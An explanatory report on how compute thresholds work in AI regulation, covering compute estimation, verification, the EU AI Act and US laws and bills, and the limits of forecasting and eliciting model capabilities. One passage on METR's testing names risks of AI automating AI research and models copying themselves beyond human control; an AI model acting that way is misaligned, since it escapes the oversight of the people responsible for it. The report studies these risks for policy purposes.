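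A developer may also add reinforcement learning later, and the architecture formula can seriously underestimate the compute it uses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and then trains on the results, so producing the attempts may take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the total.

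Some developers may move towards continuous training, where they keep updating a model instead of completing one large run. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of that model's lifecycle. This stops a developer from resetting the compute count by renaming an update, but it also means there may be no single moment when the developer knows the final total.

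Mixture-of-experts models cause a different kind of error. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so P should include only the parameters that are active. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, training it on 50 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the full 500 billion would make the estimate ten times too high.

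Counting the compute for a model assembled from others is less clear-cut. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Commission counts the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, though they had seen no evidence of it.

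### Should post-training count?

The Commission counts post-training compute, whereas Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. Their reasons were that fine-tuning used little compute at the time, that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and that developers often fine-tune the same model many times. Recalculating the total for every version would be a burden, especially when other companies do the fine-tuning.

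The Commission had less freedom to choose, because the AI Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, expressly include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in training compute. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out.

The disagreement made little practical difference when post-training was small. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest fine-tuning share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14% of pre-training compute. For a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, adding 14% would bring the total to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold.

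But the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the total compute for its R1 reasoning model to post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. At that share, a model with the same 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training would use 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is exactly the threshold, and any further training would exceed it.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters, including post-training. He and his co-authors acknowledge that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen how large a share of DeepSeek's training compute would go to post-training. Counting post-training is now the better rule, because leaving it out would let developers move a growing part of their work outside the threshold.

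Counting the compute used in post-training does not capture its full effect. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Post-training that adds a quarter to a model's total compute might therefore increase its capabilities by much more than that.

### Who knows the figure?

Developers have the records needed to calculate training compute, but they rarely publish the result. According to the European Commission, EU rules require them to include information on computational resources in their technical documentation and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Some developers of open models are exempt from this documentation requirement unless their model poses systemic risk.

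Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes enough detail, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Closed models are much harder to estimate. The 2026 table of models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a column for training compute but no figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

Outsiders know more about companies' total computing capacity than about the compute used to train individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates the capacity of five leading developers. But companies divide that capacity between research, training and running models for customers, so outsiders cannot tell from the total how much went into any one model. For example, 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, either in one very large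 training run or across many small experiments.

### What could outsiders verify?

An authority can begin by comparing the developer's hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but a developer could still invent a consistent set of figures. Smaller differences are weak evidence, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

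Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already collect data for billing and for monitoring performance. If a customer rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them for several weeks, it is probably training a large model. The cloud company can then estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak performance, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. It could also measure data traffic to get a more precise estimate. But both methods give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

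An upper limit is least useful close to the threshold. Running 5,000 H100 chips for 47 days at 40% utilisation gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a cloud company that assumed 60% would calculate 1.2 × 10²⁵. The company could not tell from the rental record alone whether the model had crossed the EU threshold. For the run with 50,000 chips, even 20% utilisation gives more than seven times the threshold, so the main uncertainty is whether the customer used the chips for one model.

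A developer could also avoid this check by dividing a run among several cloud companies or using its own data centres. If the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, the evidence is not independent. Authorities also face legal obstacles. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities access to cloud companies' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. As a voluntary alternative, they suggest that developers ask their cloud company for data to support their own reports.

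None of this helps if an authority does not know about a training run. To find undeclared runs, it could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. It could also keep a register of large computing clusters, look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protect employees who report violations. Customer records and a register would show which companies could carry out a large run, but the authority would still need evidence that one of them had done so.

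## Writing a compute trigger into law

An estimate of training compute has legal effect only once a law attaches a duty to it. The law's drafters must choose a threshold, decide when a developer counts as having reached it, and specify what the developer must then do. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore work differently, because one may require action when a company commits chips to training and the other only when customers get the model.

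### The EU procedure

The EU's AI Act regulates capability and uses compute as evidence of it. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. Nobody can apply that test to an unfinished model, so the article presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

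Article 52 sets out the procedure for the provider, which is the Act's name for the company that puts the model on the market:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met".
2. With its notification, the provider may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
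3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the class, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.
4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users.
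5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

Recital 112 explains why the two weeks can start before the model reaches the threshold. Training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

How much earlier notice is due depends on the run. Suppose a provider starts a 90-day run on 1 June that will use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady rate. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 July, so a rule that counted only completed operations would require notice by 15 July. But the provider knew the total when it started, so notice is due by 15 June. If it settled the plan in mid-April, notice is due at the end of April.

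But the Act doesn't guarantee notice before training starts. A provider that settles its plan the day before a run can notify the Commission almost two weeks into it. That is early enough for the Commission's AI Office to anticipate new models and start talking to providers, which are the purposes given in Recital 112. It would be too late for a regulator that wanted to check a developer's defences against theft before training starts. The recital also says that early notice matters most for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

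Early notice also makes step 2 harder for the provider, which has to submit its arguments with the notification. Before training, the provider can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

### What the American laws and bills count

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied at an earlier stage than the EU rule. It required companies to report "ongoing or planned activities" to train powerful models, and the security measures that would protect the training. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was meant to cover small biological models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on any training run that a company planned to start within six months, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had issued a final rule.

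California's SB 1047 depended even more on an early measure. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. "Before beginning to initially train" such a model, a developer would have needed several safeguards, including cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. To meet that deadline, the developer would have had to know before training that the bill covered its planned model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

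A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure but imposes much lighter duties. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. The threshold is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law therefore covers a developer from the first day of a run that the developer intends to take past the threshold.

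Few duties apply on that day, though. Developers owe a transparency report by the time they release a model, and an incident report after an incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased models, and this duty does matter during training. But the words "has trained" have no time limit, so a company that has trained one frontier model is already a frontier developer when it plans the next, and its intentions matter mainly for its first.

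New York's RAISE Act originally had a test based on the cost of compute. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and the main remaining difference is RAISE's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, and finds that all of them use the same threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations. The House draft adds a revenue test even for the basic category of frontier developer.

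Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers would have to submit these systems to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

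The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, borrows much of California's wording. It covers a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", but omits California's phrase about intended compute. Because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer in the first week of a run could argue that no such model exists yet. That argument would fail in California, where the developer's intention to use that much compute is enough.

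Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips, but could only raise it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold.

| Text | Compute threshold | Size test | When its main duties apply | Status in December 2026 |
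|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notice once the provider knows the model will exceed the threshold | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Planned training | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Before training | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Internal use, release and incidents | In force |
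| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Mainly release and incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | None | Before deployment | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending | Safety framework within 90 days of qualifying; later audits | Not enacted |

### Does any law license training?

None of the laws in force in this table requires a license to train a model. The EU's law requires providers to notify the Commission and meet continuing duties. A provider that has notified the Commission can carry on training while it waits for an answer, although the Commission can later restrict a model or order its recall. California's law requires disclosure but imposes no waiting period.

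The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer to licensing release. It would make deployment conditional on compliance, but compliance means taking part in the testing programme and handing over code, data and other materials on request. A developer could comply fully, get bad test results and still deploy. To work as a licence, the bill would also have to specify which results rule out deployment.

The FRONTIER Act applies the word "licensed" to the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, rather than to AI models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licence would make the developer wait until the government is satisfied. This power instead lets the developer proceed until the government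 finds a problem, so dangerous development could continue if the government knows too little to recognise the danger.

The US government has stopped models without either kind of statute. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The absence of a licensing law therefore protects developers less than it seems to, and they have a reason to want a written procedure.

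The usual argument against licensing is that it causes delay. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months. The authority would also have to base a licence to train on forecasts of the danger, although it could check the developer's security and record.

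### A filter, followed by tests

Heim and Koessler favor compute partly because it correlates roughly with risk and is available early. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. It rises with cost, so it tends to select companies that can afford to comply. They conclude that compute is the best available measure for finding models that deserve attention, but a poor one for deciding what to do about them. Pistillo and colleagues also treat it as an initial filter.

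The resulting rule has two stages. A developer whose plan exceeds the threshold notifies the authority, and tests then determine which safeguards the model needs. The tests can correct the first stage when it flags a harmless model, but not when it misses a dangerous one, because models below the threshold aren't tested.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill follows this design most openly. Its statement of purposes, which congress.wiki reproduces, calls for regulatory decisions based on "empirical testing", and compute only determines which systems are tested. In California, the second stage is mostly the developer's own risk assessment.

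Only the EU deals with both kinds of error. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. In California, a model above the threshold remains a frontier model even if tests find no dangerous abilities, and no official can designate a model below the threshold. California's rule is more predictable as a result, because a developer in Europe can't be sure that staying under 10²⁵ FLOP will keep its model from being designated.

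In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, is open to the same objection, but it puts a lighter burden on developers when the filter catches a harmless model. Under SB 53 the developer mainly has to write reports, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to build safeguards before training.

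### Is early knowledge the reason for choosing compute?

One reason the AI Act gives for using compute is that it can be known early, but lawmakers could have had other reasons too. One way to test how much early knowledge matters is to imagine replacing compute with a measure that nobody could know until release, and see which duties would stop working.

If the trigger could be measured only after training, SB 1047 would not work, because its safeguards had to be in place before training. The reporting of planned activities under Executive Order 14110 would fail for the same reason. The EU procedure would still work in part, because providers could notify the Commission, but much later than Recital 112 intends. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would need only a small adjustment, since it tests models between training and release and so needs a measure that is available shortly before release.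 California's transparency reports and incident reports would work as before. Its rules on internal use and unreleased models would work less well, though mainly for companies that had never trained a frontier model.

Early knowledge is therefore essential to the three texts that regulate plans, but Trump revoked one of them and Newsom vetoed another. Most of the surviving US laws and bills could have used a measure that becomes available later, so there must be another reason they still rely on counts of operations.

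Legal certainty is a plausible reason for using a numerical threshold. A company or a court can compare records with 10²⁶ operations more easily than it can decide whether a model is "dangerous". This explanation fits the American texts well, especially the bills that give officials little power to change the number. It fits the EU less well, because the Commission's power to designate models weakens the certainty that the number provides. Certainty also can't explain why lawmakers chose compute over other numbers, since a threshold of $500 million in revenue is just as definite.

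There is less evidence that lawmakers chose compute because outsiders can verify it. If they had, one would expect them to set up the checks. Executive Order 14110 partly did this by requiring reports on very large computing clusters as well as on models. The later American texts rely mostly on what developers report about their own runs, with penalties for false statements. Revenue is easier to verify because companies already have auditors for it.

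**Sparing small firms** explains much more of the American record. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its supporters responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Dean W. Ball's model statute applies its transparency duties only to the largest developers, with the stated aim of protecting small businesses and startups.

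But the revenue tests suggest that legislators did not trust compute alone to spare small firms as training became cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic figure of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁵ might cost around $7 million, which many startups could raise.

**Industry support** overlaps with this explanation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the concessions in the bill came from negotiating with its opponents. Most companies in the industry can easily accept a high threshold because it exempts them. This helps explain why the threshold is high and why changes to it are limited. It does less to explain why the threshold is measured in compute, since companies could have bargained just as well over one in dollars.

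Lawmakers may also have used compute thresholds because earlier rules did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in US bills to Executive Order 14110. The order needed an early measure because it covered planned training, and later drafters kept its number even when their bills' duties applied at release. If so, a dozen bills with the figure 10²⁶ would be poor evidence that a dozen drafters separately decided early knowledge matters. Copying isn't necessarily careless, since a company benefits if the same number applies in every state.

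The measures differ in when anyone can know them and how much they reveal about danger:

| Measure | When it becomes available | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | A rough idea of capability |
| Training cost | Before training, as a budget | Much the same, but also changes with prices |
| Company revenue | After the accounting period | Ability to pay for compliance |
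| Number of users | After launch | How many people a fault could affect |
| Capability tests | During or after training | What the model can do under test conditions |

Regulators can know compute early, but that doesn't fully explain why they would choose it over training cost, because a company knows its budget as soon as it knows its compute. The case for compute also depends on its closer connection with capability and on its stability, since it doesn't change when chip prices fall or a company negotiates a discount.

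Legislators will accept a measure that can be known only after launch, such as the number of users, when the harm allows them to wait. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission designates those that reach the threshold, and the extra duties apply four months later.

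This threshold provides legal certainty and spares small firms without requiring regulators to know anything in advance. It works because the risks the law addresses, such as the spread of illegal content, grow with the audience. A service with 1 million users can do less damage than it could with 45 million, so the Commission has time to count users. But an AI model with a dangerous ability might cause its worst harm through a single user, or during a test before it has any users.

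The AI Act also contains this kind of late measure. Annex XIII lists a model's reach among the criteria for designation, and presumes that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law therefore uses compute to trigger the first notice and market reach to make corrections later. This is good evidence that EU legislators chose compute partly because it can be known early. The evidence is much weaker for the American laws, and a mixture of imitation, a desire for certainty and concern for small firms explains them better.

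Revenue tests can even delay coverage, because they depend on past revenue. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and the FRONTIER Act's uses revenue from the previous 36 months. A well-funded laboratory that has never sold anything can therefore train a model as large as any competitor's without qualifying as a large developer. Its compute would be known in advance, but the heavier duties would not apply until it had earned enough revenue.

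### Where the 10²⁵ proposal comes from

By the end of 2026, the American argument was about a lower threshold. On 17 October, Sacks objected on X to a safety bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times that threshold.

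In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. The framework applies to developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ training FLOP, but only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calls the later draft bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft therefore probably has the same threshold, as Sacks says. Neither CNA's report nor the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a compute figure for the draft, and Baker Botts takes its account of the size test from the framework.

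Amodei's essay contains no such figure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute limits, proposes no numerical values, and would exempt smaller companies.

Four hypothetical developers show how much the size test matters. Each offers its model in the EU, and its finances have not changed in three years.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
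|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP; $20m annual revenue; $100m annual AI spending | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP; no revenue; $2bn annual AI spending | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties only | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Covered |
| Established company: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; $10bn annual AI revenue; $8bn annual AI spending | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
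| The same company with a model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Heavier duties | Very large developer | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The laboratory does not meet the revenue test, despite spending $6 billion. The June framework closes that gap by requiring a developer to meet only one of its two financial tests.

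Sacks's objection is therefore weak against the framework as written, because the startup in the table is exempt however much compute it uses, until its revenue or spending grows enormously. His objection would be much stronger against the EU's law, which has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and no size test. He could also reply that the exemption may not last, since the framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and a company that spends less than $1 billion today may soon spend more. But thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds almost no rulemaking power in the draft bill. An agency with so little power would struggle to extend the law to smaller companies.

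Under the lower threshold, the law would still cover the cheaper models of a company that already spends billions, including models that use new techniques to do more with less compute. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, and suggests adding a capability threshold over time.

The draft bill would give the government only a narrow power to stop a model. CNA reports that the government could block a model only if it foresaw an imminent catastrophe that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other federal agency could order a suspension. Cimino says that a court could halt internal use as well as release. Bullock considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has stronger rulemaking and emergency powers, but he prefers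 the draft bill's provisions on auditors' access to information.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November go well beyond the draft. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Bullock responded that he agrees with many of these ideas, but that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted contained none of them (Common Dreams, 2026).

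A power to block training would not amount to a licence if developers could start without asking. The authority would also need a way to decide, on the day a run starts, whether it counts as frontier training. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, but a new model has no capabilities to measure on that day. The authority could instead test the developer's previous model and refuse to let the developer train a stronger one until its security was adequate. For established companies, this would provide a capability measure before training.

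A new company has no previous model to test, and a developer that changes its methods may produce a model very unlike its last one. In both cases, the authority would have to rely on planned compute or spending to decide whether to examine the run. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection in the same Common Dreams report, which is that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, capability would be a more relevant legal criterion than compute, but no one could apply it dependably.

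## Judging capability before release

Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and this doubt applies both before and after training. Forecasts made before training rely on smaller or earlier models. After training, the developer can test the model itself, but the score depends heavily on the test conditions.

### Predicting loss

Developers can predict a model's loss, the measure of its errors, much better than its abilities. They train several small models in the same way, compare their losses and fit a curve called a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

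L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the developer estimates from the small runs. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute rises, but it never falls below c.

Suppose c is 1, and runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP have losses of 2, 1.8 and 1.64. The part of the loss above 1 shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will have a loss of about 1.26. The three small runs used to make this forecast together take only about 0.01% as much compute as the large one.

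OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with high accuracy from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training started but used no results from the run, so it could in principle have done so before training.

### Why abilities are harder to predict

A regulator can do little with a predicted loss, because nobody knows what loss a model needs before it can, say, plan a cyberattack. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short programs. It used the formula

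−average of log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. For a single problem that a small model solves in 10% of attempts, the left-hand side is 2.3. If it falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in compute, a model with 1,000 times the compute will have a value of about 0.5, which means a pass rate of 61%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on each group. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

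The method works only if every small model solves each problem at least once, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. This seriously limits its use for safety, because small models may never succeed at the most dangerous tasks, which leaves a developer with no trend to extend.

Trends can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of whether it won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples at the start are misleading because the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended it would have underestimated GPT-4's performance on this task.

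*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%, so it chooses the wrong answer even though it gives the correct one twice the probability the small model did. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore also predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

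Researchers measured how scoring methods affect the relationship between compute and performance in five families of models on twelve tests. On a set of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer was closely related to compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers counted only the listed answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, the share of questions with this correlation fell to about 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

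*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the study. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another with different models and a different number of answer choices. These studies used models much smaller than today's most advanced ones, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

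Some results are more encouraging. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve relating loss to task performance. But the study averaged accuracy over five tests. For tests that its models nearly always failed, it replaced accuracy with a measure of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can improve gradually even while the model keeps failing. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found smoother trends with this measure than with accuracy, which varied considerably on individual tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier research that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

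Developers can forecast a model's general level of ability much better than any particular ability. This is a problem for regulators concerned with biological weapons or hacking, who need to know about particular abilities. A new company's models are especially hard to assess. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of similar models of different sizes or useful test scores from many models. A company training its first model with a new architecture may have neither.

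### Forecasting what agents will do

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best scores models would reach on a test. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a model's general ability and then used it to predict the score. These four measured general ability either by a single number summarising results on many tests or by an Elo rating, based on people's choices between two models' answers.

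To check the methods, each was fitted to the older models in a set of 38 existing ones and then used to predict the scores of the newer models. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| How the method predicts the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary of many tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

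The two most accurate methods started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But an authority can't use a date to decide which models to regulate, since every model released on the same day would get the same forecast. Compute was less accurate in this comparison, but it distinguishes a small model from a large one.

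They then forecast that in January 2026, agents with simple tools would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would solve 87%. This 33-point gap is about four times the typical error of the best forecasting method, so the tools around a model may matter more than the choice of forecasting method.

Forecasts of dates were much less certain. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026. Their 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for an authority to base plans on.

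### Forecasts as legal evidence

The EU accepts forecasts as evidence despite these problems. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission says the provider should support this argument with what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". The Commission will weigh those results together with the model's compute and how far that compute exceeds the threshold.

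This is a reasonable use of forecasts, because the Commission mainly needs to know how a model compares overall with the most advanced ones. Average scores can help with that comparison, although they would be weak evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. The Commission's standard for "high-impact capabilities" also changes over time.

A provider making this argument has a reason to forecast low scores, whereas OpenAI had good reason to predict GPT-4's performance accurately. The rules reduce the risk of a biased forecast by making the provider prove its case and by keeping its duties in force while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must still notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. That presumably includes a model turning out much stronger than forecast.

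Tests of an earlier model can also provide evidence about a later one. After testing GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to create certain serious risks. These included AI automating AI research and models copying themselves beyond human control. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered it a low-risk improvement of this kind.

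METR estimated the newer model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is how long people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself can run.

This supports using tests of a developer's previous model to decide whether the developer may train the next one. But METR's conclusion depended on the newer model having no changes in architecture, training or access to tools that seriously affected risk. An authority would need to know whether there were any such changes before relying on the earlier test.

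### Getting a model to show its best performance

Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly, but a low score may only mean that they set up the test badly. Getting a model to perform its best is called elicitation, and it includes writing good instructions, providing useful tools and allowing enough computing time. Testers of agents also need a harness, or scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its memory.

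In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified using a simple harness with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. With the best public harness, the same model solved 62.2%. If a law had set a threshold of 50%, the model would have been below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be. In this test, a model must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

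The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, and shortens long conversations to fit in its memory. Astra scored at least 96.7% with that harness at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

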